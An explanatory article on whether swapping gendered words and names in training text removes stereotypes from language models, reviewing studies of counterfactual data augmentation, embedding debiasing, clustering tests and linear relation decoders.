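# Can swapping gendered words and names remove stereotypes from language models?

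## Swapping words in training text, and what it leaves unchanged

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. Along with grammar and facts, it learns the associations in that text, including stereotypes. If most of the engineers in the text are men, for example, the model becomes more likely to predict "he" after "the engineer". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) tries to prevent this by changing the training text. Researchers list word pairs such as "he" and "she", make a copy of the text with the words in each pair swapped, and train the model on the original and the copy together. The combined text refers to engineers as "she" as often as "he".

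The method dates from 2018 and people still use it widely. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the standard to improve on. But besides linking "engineer" with "he", a stereotype about engineers may involve first names, sports, degree subjects and turns of phrase, none of which are on the list of words to swap. Whether swapping the listed words affects the unlisted ones depends partly on how models form associations.

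### How associations form

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" appears several times more often than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave the ordinary case unsaid. Counting only adjacent words would therefore wrongly suggest that nursing is a male job. Word embeddings give each word a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for words used in similar ways. They place "nurse" closer to "female" because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears.

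Something similar holds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, early in training, the weights of a simplified transformer stay close to combinations of three statistics of the text: which word directly follows which, which words are interchangeable in the sense that the same words tend to precede them, and which words appear earlier in the same passage. So a name can become linked to a job because the two appear in the same passages, or because the name tends to follow the same words as other names that appear with the job.

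Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished direct from indirect bias. Direct bias is an association between an explicit group word and a supposedly neutral one, such as "she" and "nurse". Indirect bias is an association between two supposedly neutral words that comes from their shared link to a group. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football" in an embedding trained on Google News, and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its association with "softball". Not every such pairing is a bias, since "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but would be associated anyway.

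A relation is a type of link that holds across many pairs, with each link written as a triple such as (nurse, has gender, woman). In the same embedding, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" was close to "king" minus "queen", so something like a single gender relation seems to connect many pairs of words. This difference was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". If a stereotype is part of that relation, editing pronouns might not change it.

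A proxy is a cue that reveals group membership without naming it. In an example from *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), replacing "cornerback", a position in American football, with "volleyball" on a profile page moves the profile closer to "hostess" than to "cab driver". First names are a more familiar proxy. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), language models predicted people's occupations from short biographies more accurately when the apparent gender of the first name matched the stereotype of the job.

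### The 2018 method, step by step

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name CDA in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They first measured bias by changing only the gendered word in a sentence and comparing the scores the model assigns to the two versions. For a language model, this means comparing the log-probability of, for example, "doctor" as the next word after "He is a" and after "She is a". The bias for an occupation is the average difference over a few such templates. The overall score is the average size of the bias across all occupations, ignoring its direction.

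The remedy also swaps gendered words. Lu and colleagues picked the word pairs by hand, and *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) counts 124 of them. Most are obvious ("he" and "she", "king" and "queen", "actor" and "actress"), but the list also includes "stags" and "hinds". The naive version replaces every listed word in a sentence with its partner and adds the new sentence to the training set. The correct answer for the copy is the same as for the original. If "the doctor" and "he" refer to the same person in the original, "the doctor" and "she" refer to the same person in the copy.

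The naive swap also turns Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues added a grammar rule that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. They used part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

They tried both versions on a small recurrent network, a type of model that has since fallen out of use for this purpose, trained on Wikipedia text. Before any swapping, the average gap in log-probability was 0.054, so an occupation was about 5 or 6% more likely after one pronoun than after the other. The naive swap cut the gap by 85%, and the grammar version cut it by only 46%. Neither made the model much worse at prediction. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose from 83.4 to 83.6 with the naive swap and to 84.0 with the grammar version. In two systems for coreference resolution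 (working out which words refer to the same person), the grammar version removed about two thirds of the bias and changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

These results are good, but they cover only direct bias. The test sentences differ in "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", which are all on the list of swapped words. Lu and colleagues noted that one would expect naive augmentation to neutralise a bias they had defined by the naive swap. A model could score zero for bias on this test and still associate engineering with other words linked to men, such as "football" or "Tom".

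### One hundred engineers

A little algebra shows why. Suppose each passage contains exactly one group word, g, and call everything else in the passage x. Write p(g, x) for the share of passages in the original text with that combination, and ḡ for the partner of g. Augmentation adds one swapped copy of every passage, so the new shares are

p′(g, x) = ½ [p(g, x) + p(ḡ, x)].

Since g can take only two values, the two terms in the brackets add up to p(x), the share of passages with remainder x, whichever group word they contain. So p′(g, x) = ½ p(x). CDA works in the sense that the two group words are now equally likely given any x. Summing p′(g, x) over both values of g gives p′(x) = p(x), so CDA leaves the distribution of everything except the group word unchanged, including every association between unlisted words.

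In an invented example, the training text has 100 sentences about engineers and 100 about nurses. Of the engineer sentences, 90 use "he", 10 use "she", 60 mention football and 30 name Tom. Of the nurse sentences, 10 use "he", 90 use "she", 20 mention football and 3 name Tom. Tom is always "he", and nobody else is named.

| Share of sentences | Original text | Naive swap | Grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
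| "he" among engineer sentences | 90% | 50% | 65% |
| "he" among nurse sentences | 10% | 50% | 51.5% |
| "he" among sentences naming Tom | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Football among engineer sentences | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tom among engineer sentences | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Engineers among football sentences | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Engineers among sentences naming Tom | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Only the rows with "he" in them move. Football remains an engineer's sport, and Tom remains ten times as common among the engineers as among the nurses. (A later variant swaps a random half of the documents in place without adding a copy; on average it yields the same shares.)

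The last column shows the drawback of the grammar rule. Tom's 30 engineer sentences go into the copy with "he" intact, so they appear twice. Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed this problem with a sentence about a powerful executive named Tom, and argued that the rule can strengthen the tie between "he" and "executive". They are right about raw counts, since "he" now appears with "engineer" 130 times, up from 90. Its share still falls from 90% to 65%, and a model that learns to predict words is fitting shares. But the share can rise too. Suppose 60 of 100 engineer sentences name a man and use "he", while the other 40 have "he" 15 times and "she" 25 times. "He" starts at 75%. After copying, the 60 sentences that name a man become 120, and the rest split evenly into 40 with "he" and 40 with "she". "He" is then in 160 of 200 sentences, or 80%. The share rises like this whenever women outnumber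 men among the unnamed engineers. To remedy the problem, Hall Maudslay and colleagues added first names to the list of words to swap.

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, described the same limit in tabular data, where swapping gender raises no grammatical problems. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and for every man in the data they added an otherwise identical woman, and the reverse. The classifiers scored much better on standard measures of fairness between groups. But the researchers warned that job category probably still correlated with each person's original sex, and that a classifier could still use it to discriminate.

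*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) proves that training on augmented data is as good as training on data that never had the unwanted correlation, provided that each added example is exactly what the passage would have been had the attribute been different. A female counterpart of Tom would presumably not be called Tom, and she might not play football. Changing one pronoun instead produces a passage that is rare in real text.

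### What would have to happen for Tom

A model that fitted the swapped text perfectly would give "he" and "she" equal odds after "engineer". It would still link Tom to engineering at the old rate, because the swap leaves that rate unchanged in the text. Weakening the link would make its predictions worse. So if training on swapped text does weaken the link, the cause must be how the model generalises from the words that changed to words that did not.

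The naive swap could plausibly weaken the link between a name and a stereotyped job. After the swap, "she" appears with Tom as often as "he" does, and the same is true of Mary. In the terms of Im and colleagues, who did not study swapping, the contexts of the two names have grown more alike. This may matter little for a name that often appears with "engineer", but it could matter more for a rare name. If Tobias never shares a sentence with "engineer", the original text still links them indirectly, because Tobias appears with "he" and "he" appears with "engineer". The naive swap removes that link, though if Tobias plays football, a second indirect link remains through football. Under the grammar rule, even the first link partly survives, because Tobias still appears with "he" and "he" keeps some of its association with engineering.

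The counts in a training set are an uncertain guide to how far real models follow such paths. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared a model's behaviour with its whole pretraining text and concluded that imbalances in the text strongly influence the model and are even amplified by it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a much looser fit at a later stage. It followed OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data, through the rounds of further training that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the first round's data, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and the mentions of most of the fifteen occupations studied leaned male. Yet the odds that the model would make a worker of unstated gender a woman rose to 2.3 times those of the raw model after that round, and to 3.1 times after the last.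 The raw model's occupational stereotypes still persisted. The experiment did not involve swapping words, so it does not test CDA, but it suggests that a model's overall preference for "she" can change a lot while its associations between jobs and genders stay mostly the same.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The derivation allowed only one group word per passage, but real passages often mention two people. In "The doctor said he would call, and the nurse said she would wait," the swap reverses both pronouns together. Across the original and the copy, the doctor and the nurse are each male half the time, but whenever the nurse is "she", the doctor is "he". A model that has just read about a female nurse is therefore likely to predict a male doctor. The swap makes each group word independent of the unlisted words around it, but not of the other group words.

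The algebra also requires every group word to have a partner that swaps back to it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues list words that have no partner, such as "uterus" and "breastfeed". These stay in x and still indicate the original gender after the pronoun is swapped. Some pairs also do harm. Matching "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a word for men, which it no longer is. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied a popular version of the swap to real biographies, and it turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The same word list left out "herself", so Laura, who had taught herself some Python, became Anthony, who had taught "herself" some Python.

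Such errors are common. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) had a person check 100 decisions made by a conventional swapping program on web, news and encyclopedia text. The decisions were correct 40% of the time for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. When a language model chose and vetted the replacements, the figure for gender rose to 77%. Parihar and colleagues have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context around it, so that it reads like natural text. This may well make the trained model more fluent, but it also changes x, so unlisted associations are no longer guaranteed to stay the same, and how they change depends on what the rewriting model tends to write.

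Many current implementations are also one-sided, meaning they do not keep the original text next to the altered copy. Görge and colleagues' program replaced words for men with words for women about half the time and never did the reverse. On the invented corpus, this takes "he" among the engineers from 90% to 45%, which is close to even, but it also takes "he" among the nurses from 10% to 5%, which makes the female stereotype worse. Much the same happened when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on text that they had treated this way and stripped of its most strongly worded stereotypes. They had the model complete sentences about each of twenty occupations. The gendered words it used went from 79% male to 64% female for stereotypically male jobs, and from 71% female to 85% female for stereotypically female jobs.

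Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on similar text with nothing swapped, a control that much earlier work had left out. On the job sentences, this ordinary fine-tuning left the male jobs at 80% male and brought the female jobs down to 60% female, which confirms that the swapped text made the difference. On a standard benchmark built from Reddit conversations, the control suggests that swapping did not cause the improvement. The bias score, where zero is ideal, went from −4.75 to −1.41 after training on the swapped text and to −1.16 after training on the unswapped text.

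## Word embeddings: do neutral words still cluster by gender after debiasing?

Word embeddings, which much language software relied on in the 2010s, give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Current language models compute a new vector each time a word appears, so the embedding results, which date from 2016 to 2020, concern an older technology. But fixed vectors make indirect bias unusually easy to measure. One can check whether debiasing has weakened the association between "nurse" and "receptionist" by comparing the distance between their vectors before and after.

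### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues' Google News embedding uses word2vec, which here represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, scaled to length one. The similarity of two words is the dot product of their vectors (found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results), which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a vector that points roughly from male to female. A single pair is unreliable because gendered words can have other uses. For example, "man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb. So Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including "daughter" and "son" and "Mary" and "John", and found the gender direction, g, that best accounts for all ten differences. A word's dot product with g measures how far it leans towards one gender. Across 327 occupations, the average lean, ignoring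 its sign, was 0.08.

They then removed the lean in two steps. The first, neutralise, subtracts the gender component from a word's vector w and rescales the result to length one:

w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / |w − (w·g) g|

The debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues removes the gender component from every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". They picked out 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

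The second step, equalise, deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It averages the two vectors, takes the gender component out of the average to get a vector ν, and places the two words at equal distances on either side of it:

grandmother′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g

grandfather′ = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

A neutralised word such as "babysit" has no component along g, so it is now exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather".

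This worked well on direct bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" from the embedding, and crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard benchmarks stayed almost the same. For indirect bias, they gave only an example. After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations that lean most towards "softball" and away from "football", but "bookkeeper" still was. They pointed out that nobody knows how much of such an association is due to gender, which makes success hard to measure.

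### Neutral words keep their neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested for indirect bias. They discarded the words that the method treats as gendered, and from the remaining 26,189 took the 500 that leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female before debiasing. They then split these 1,000 words into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors and was given no gender labels. In the original embedding, the groups matched the male-leaning and female-leaning sets for 99.9% of the words. After projection, they still matched for 92.5%, compared with about 50% for random sorting.

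They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It was right 98.25% of the time before projection and 88.88% after. In a third test, they correlated each word's original lean with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

Gonen and Goldberg repeated all these tests on GN-GloVe, a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues. It retrains GloVe, another popular embedding, to push gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Every score fell after debiasing, but most fell only slightly.

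| Test | word2vec | After projection | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

So "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argued that this clustering is the more worrying kind of bias. A program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to prefer some male-leaning words, then extend that preference to other male-leaning words without seeing a pronoun.

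However, the 92.5% reflects more than stereotyping. The female words include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are hardly neutral, and the male words include "training camp" and "knee surgery", presumably because most sports reporting is about men. If k-means had only separated sport from clothes and family life, its groups would still match gender fairly well. The distinction between topic and stereotype matters when deciding how much of the similarity a debiasing method should remove, but it hardly matters for a résumé screener, since a topic that reveals gender is a proxy for it.

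### Why the distances survive

Split each word's vector into its component along g and everything else. If the two gender components are a and b, and the remainders are w⊥ and v⊥, the similarity of the words is

w·v = ab + w⊥·v⊥

Neutralising removes ab, the product of two words' gender leans, from their similarity and rescales the rest. For two occupations with the average lean of 0.08, ab is 0.0064, so their similarity hardly changes.

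Even for strongly gendered words, much of the pattern survives. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (Yang and Feng, 2019) reports that in GloVe, "dancer" has a similarity of 0.27 with "nurse" and 0.09 with "colonel". "Nurse" leans female by 0.21 and "colonel" leans male by 0.18. If "dancer" leans female as much as "nurse" does, neutralising lowers its similarity with "nurse" to 0.24 and raises its similarity with "colonel" to 0.13. The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.10, but "dancer" is still clearly closer to "nurse". The remaining gap comes from other contexts that dancers and nurses share and colonels do not.

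Projection changes vectors after training and CDA changes the text before it, but the two methods are similar. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a 2019 result that projection is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. "Unbiased" presumably means balanced between the two words of each pair, which is also what CDA aims for. If so, CDA should leave neutral words clustered too, as the arithmetic of what a swap leaves unchanged also suggests.

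### Adding names to the swap

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large news archive, and compared projection with several kinds of swapping. Plain CDA reduced direct bias but did not fix indirect bias, meaning that neutral words still clustered by gender.

One of their tests uses names, which plain CDA does not swap. It measures whether men's names such as John and Kevin are closer to career words, and women's names such as Amy and Lisa closer to family words. The score, d, is the size of the difference relative to the spread among the words, and it cannot exceed 2. On Gigaword, d was 1.74 with no treatment and 1.79 after plain CDA. In a similar test of mathematics and art, which used words on the swap list such as "he" and "she", d fell from 1.32 to 0.67. So plain CDA halved the score for the words it swapped but did not reduce it for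 names. The Wikipedia results are harder to interpret, because the score fell only from 1.64 to 1.58 even for the listed words. Because d is divided by the spread, it can stay high when all the associations shrink together.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed two changes. The first was counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which swaps gendered words in place in a random half of the documents. They worried that copying the whole corpus would give the text strange statistics, with almost every word occurring an even number of times and none occurring exactly once. CDS avoids this, and training is faster because the corpus does not double in size.

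The second change, the names intervention, extends the swap from 124 word pairs to first names. It takes the 2,500 most common names of each gender from United States Social Security records and pairs each man's name with a woman's name that is similar in both frequency and gender-specificity. Matching on frequency alone might pair Taylor, which both men and women use, with John, so a man called Taylor would become a man called John. If only gender-specificity counted, James might be paired with the much rarer Sybil, which would then appear mostly in contexts that used to contain James and become a new male signal. The intervention therefore plots every name by how many men and how many women have it, and uses a standard matching algorithm to find the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Software that recognises names in text prevents the ordinary words "rose" and "mark" from being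 swapped.

The clusters did loosen when CDS included names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues scored them by V-measure, which runs from 0 (the clusters have nothing to do with gender) to 1 (they match it perfectly). It fell by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. The change looks smaller in Gonen and Goldberg's measure, the percentage of words in the cluster for their gender. If the two clusters are the same size and the errors fall evenly on both, a V-measure of 0.420 means about 86%, and 0.609 means about 92%. On Wikipedia, the classifier also still recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the words, the lowest percentage for any method they tried.

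The results also leave unclear how much of the improvement extended to unlisted words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose their 1,000 test words by how strongly gendered the words were in the untreated embedding, and they don't mention removing first names. If the test words included names, part of the fall in clustering comes from words that were on the list.

### The same names in the projection method

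To check whether any method would do better with 5,000 more words, Hall Maudslay and colleagues gave the projection method the same name pairs as extra pairs to equalise. The V-measure fell by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia.

The formulas suggest why. Equalise moves only the words in its pairs, so adding Tom and the female name paired with it to the list moves those two names but not "engineer" or "football". The swap changes the text from which the embedding learns "engineer" and "football". If both words often appear near Tom, this helps to make their vectors similar. Once the swap has replaced half of the Toms with the female name, the names near a word no longer show whether it is male-leaning or female-leaning. Equalise is also designed to keep the two names in a pair apart along g, so any names among the test words would still cluster by gender.

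Projection also removed gender where it belonged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested 506 analogies that ought to survive any debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On Gigaword, the error rate rose from 9.3% with no treatment to 27.1% with the best version of projection. On Wikipedia, it rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen no such damage, but the analogies in their benchmark were about grammar. Swapping slightly lowered the error rate compared with no treatment, perhaps because stereotypes had been causing some of the errors. It only slightly reduced the correlation between the embedding's similarities and human ratings, from 0.385 to 0.380 on Gigaword.

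Projection was still somewhat better at reducing direct bias, so the choice between the two methods depends on what the embedding is for and how much indirect association one wants to remove. Hall Maudslay and colleagues gave "engineer" and "car" as another pair, like "mathematician" and "geometry", whose link may have little to do with gender. A method that pulled the two words apart would destroy knowledge. A clustering score cannot distinguish this kind of link from the one between "receptionist" and "softball", so the ideal score is unknown and probably not 50%.

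### Removing more than one direction

Yang and Feng tried to remove gender from the relations between neutral words. Their method predicts the vector of each neutral word from the vectors of 446 gendered words, such as "mother" and "father", and subtracts the prediction. They assume that "nurse" and "mother" have little in common except gender, so whatever the vector of "mother" predicts about the vector of "nurse" must be gender.

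The assumption is doubtful, since "mother" is also closely related to families and care. Also, with 446 vectors in 300 dimensions, an unrestricted prediction could reproduce every neutral word's vector exactly, and subtracting it would leave nothing. A penalty on large coefficients prevents this, so the strength of the penalty determines how much of a word counts as gender. Yang and Feng chose a strength that worked well in practice.

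The results were mixed. The correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell from 0.82 to 0.68, compared with 0.72 for Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. "Nanny" had fewer than 10 male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours before the treatment and about 60 after it. But k-means still sorted 94.1% of the most gendered words by gender, more than the 80.5% it sorted after projection, and the classifier still recovered the gender of 90.55%, down from 99.8%. The method did very well in coreference resolution. A system using the original vectors scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that go against them, and the new vectors cut this gap to 2.0 points. Debiasing can apparently remove most of the effect of gender stereotypes on one task even when a classifier can still recover gender from the vectors.

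In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) blamed word frequency instead. When they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed noticeably, which suggests that g reflects word frequency as well as gender. They therefore removed a direction associated with frequency before applying projection. For the 1,000 most gendered words, k-means accuracy fell from 68.1% with projection alone to 59.5% on GloVe, and from 79.8% to 56.7% on word2vec.

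These are the lowest figures of any method here, but the procedure chooses which direction to remove by testing each one and picking the one whose removal gives the lowest k-means accuracy, so a low score on the same test is weak evidence. The coreference results are better evidence because they did not influence the choice. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 29.0 points to 7.7 on the harder set, while projection alone reduced it to 19.7. Even so, men's and women's names kept most of their separate ties to career and family words, with d falling only from 1.81 to 1.53. Wang and colleagues' results also show that the clustering test is unstable. For the same projection method, different studies report from 68% to 92.5%, depending on the embedding and the choice of words.

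### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, ran Gonen and Goldberg's tests on ELMo, an early model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Without debiasing, k-means matched gender for only 70.1% of the words. A classifier still recovered the gender of 85.56%, and the correlation between occupations and their neighbours was 0.89, higher than in the fixed embeddings. So gender information can be present even when clusters are weak. Some of that information may have come from the surrounding sentence. Basta and colleagues excluded sentences with explicit gender words when they measured direct bias, but they don't mention doing so for these tests.

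*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) tested CDA on BERT, a widely used model from 2018. It measured how easily a classifier can learn to predict a person's gender from the model's representation of their biography, with higher scores meaning easier prediction. The last layer of the larger BERT scored 23.08 without CDA, 20.34 when the model received CDA only after ordinary training, and 11.98 when it was trained with CDA from the start. Swapping evidently does more when a model has not yet formed its associations. However, biographies usually contain pronouns, so much of what the classifier detects may be explicit gender, which a model needs for grammar and which is not a stereotype.

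*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how much probe results depend on explicit gender markers. Hai and Li trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a single direction, on six models ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, all small by current standards. When every text contained an explicit gender marker, the probes separated the genders perfectly. When only 30% of the texts did, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. That is close to the best possible score, which was only about 0.755 because the unmarked texts contain almost no clues to gender. A weak score after debiasing may therefore mean that the test had too few clues or too few examples, and a perfect score may mean only that the model can tell "he" from "she".

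The gender direction is still useful for studying newer models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* projected the vectors of first names onto such a direction and found that their positions matched real-world statistics on the gender of people with each name. A name's position also shifted with the occupation mentioned in the surrounding text. But these positions had only a limited correlation with the models' biased predictions of people's jobs.

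## Relation decoders: how a model reads gender from jobs, degrees and traits

A gender direction can show that a model's vector for "nurse" leans female, but not how the model gets from that vector to an answer such as "woman". A model could hold a stereotype such as (nurse, has gender, woman) in more than one way. It might have learned separately that nurses, people with nursing degrees and gentle people are women. Or the vectors for all three might contain something like "female", which the model reads the same way each time. Swapping pronouns could have different effects in the two cases.

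Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) produced the most direct evidence on how models link jobs, degrees and traits to gender in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They tested whether a single linear map could turn a model's vector for any subject in a relation into the model's prediction of the object. They collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 examples, most of them plain facts such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Seven are what they call bias relations. Four of these link occupations, university degrees, character traits and first names to gender, and the others link occupations to age and names to religion and birthplace. Their main model was GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters.

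### Building a decoder from eight examples

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". GPT-J processes it in 28 layers, each of which updates a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Let s be the vector for the last token of "Miles Davis" at an early or middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model picks the next word. Everything the model does in between is a complicated function, o = F(s), which also depends on the rest of the prompt. Close to any one example s₀, calculus gives a linear approximation:

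F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. It records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Collecting the terms that do not involve s gives F(s) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b for eight examples of a relation and averaged them. Each time, they put the other seven examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer to give. The resulting relation decoder is

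LRE(s) = βWs + b

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The factor β is there because W understates how much o changes from one subject to another. In four relations that they checked, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W implied. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J.

Since b is the same for every subject, a decoder with β = 0 gives the same answer for all of them. This still matched GPT-J's answers 17% of the time, averaged over all the relations. With β = 2.25, it matched 59% of the time. Adding one fixed vector to every subject, which is how word embeddings solve analogies, did worse than the full decoder.

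The first of two tests, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top word is the same as the model's own. But a decoder could be faithful by picking up a by-product that the model never uses, so the second test, causality, runs the decoder backwards. Suppose GPT-J answers "woman" for a nurse and "man" for a carpenter, with final vectors o and o′. The change to the nurse's vector that should produce "man" is

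Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues inverted only the strongest directions of W, because a full inverse amplifies noise. They add Δs to the nurse's vector while the model is running, and the edit succeeds if the model now answers "man". (Some later methods edit neurons or layers to target stereotypes in particular.)

### High scores on few examples

The table gives GPT-J's results for six of the seven bias relations. The seventh, degrees, is missing because GPT-J gave the expected gender too rarely for Hernandez and colleagues to build a decoder. The second column shows how often a random guess among the possible answers would be right.

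| Relation | Random guess | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| First name to gender | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Character trait to gender | 50% | 77% | 97% |
| Occupation to age | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| Name to religion | 20% | 80% | 99% |
| Name to birthplace | 12.5% | 92% | 96% |

The occupation-to-gender decoder ties for the most faithful of all the relation decoders, ahead of the capital-city decoder, which is 88% faithful. So GPT-J seems to map a job to a gender at least as simply as it maps France to Paris.

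However, the samples are very small. The seven bias relations have 213 examples in total, and GPT-J answered only 96 as expected. The gender relation has just 19 occupations. Building the decoder uses eight of them, and GPT-J gave the expected gender for 9.6 of the other 11 on average. Only those count towards the 98% score, which comes from 24 random draws from the same 19 occupations. This scoring rule also excludes the jobs on which GPT-J departs from the stereotype, and these may well be the hardest for a decoder.

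A high score is also easier to get when there are only two possible answers. If GPT-J called two thirds of the occupations "young", a decoder that always gave "young" would score about the same as the 68% in the table. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, preferred causality because faithfulness can be high whenever a model keeps giving the same word.

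Causality has a different weakness. If the decoder is accurate, Δs is roughly the carpenter's vector minus the nurse's, so the edit may make the nurse's vector resemble the carpenter's in more than gender. Hernandez and colleagues looked at some of the edited model's output and found it fluent, but fluent text could still describe a nurse who works with wood. The near-perfect causality scores show that GPT-J's answer depends on the part of the vector that the edit changes, but not that this part contains only gender.

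The decoders also worked best at different depths. For first names, gender was easiest to read from the embedding, the vector a word has before the model processes any context. For occupations, it was easiest to read at layer 4. With so few examples, this difference may be noise, but it would make sense if the embedding of "Mary" already encoded gender and the model had to compute it for "nurse".

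### Using one relation's decoder on another's subjects

If a model had a separate mechanism for each relation, a decoder built from occupations should fail on university degrees. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) by applying every decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They extended the dataset to 79 relations, many with deliberately similar meanings, and used GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

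The decoders for occupations, degrees and traits worked on one another's subjects about 65% of the time, in every combination. The occupation decoder did better on traits than the decoder built from traits. Similarly, for countries, a decoder built from landmarks also worked for languages. Decoders scored zero on groups of relations that had nothing in common with their own. Christ and colleagues concluded that a decoder extracts a property, such as gender or country, rather than encoding one particular relation.

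The 65% is not directly comparable to the 98% for occupations in the first study, because the two studies measured agreement differently. Hernandez and colleagues counted agreement with the model's own answers, while Christ and colleagues counted agreement with the dataset's answers, including cases where the model's own answer might have been different.

The more serious problem is again that there are so few possible answers. A decoder that always answered "woman" would be right about half the time on any balanced gender relation, and never on a relation about countries. A decoder picks from GPT-J's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one that is right 65% of the time must at least be giving gender words. But for 19 occupations, 65% is about 12 correct answers, and random guessing between the two genders would get at least 12 right 18% of the time. So the three decoders may share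 little more than a tendency to answer with a gender.

A decoder can also work on another relation's subjects without the two relations sharing a meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because words such as "small" and "smallest" begin with the same token. Some relations that looked alike had nothing in common in the model. The researchers had grouped together relations about age, such as the typical age of people in an occupation and the name for a young animal, but none of those decoders worked on the others' subjects.

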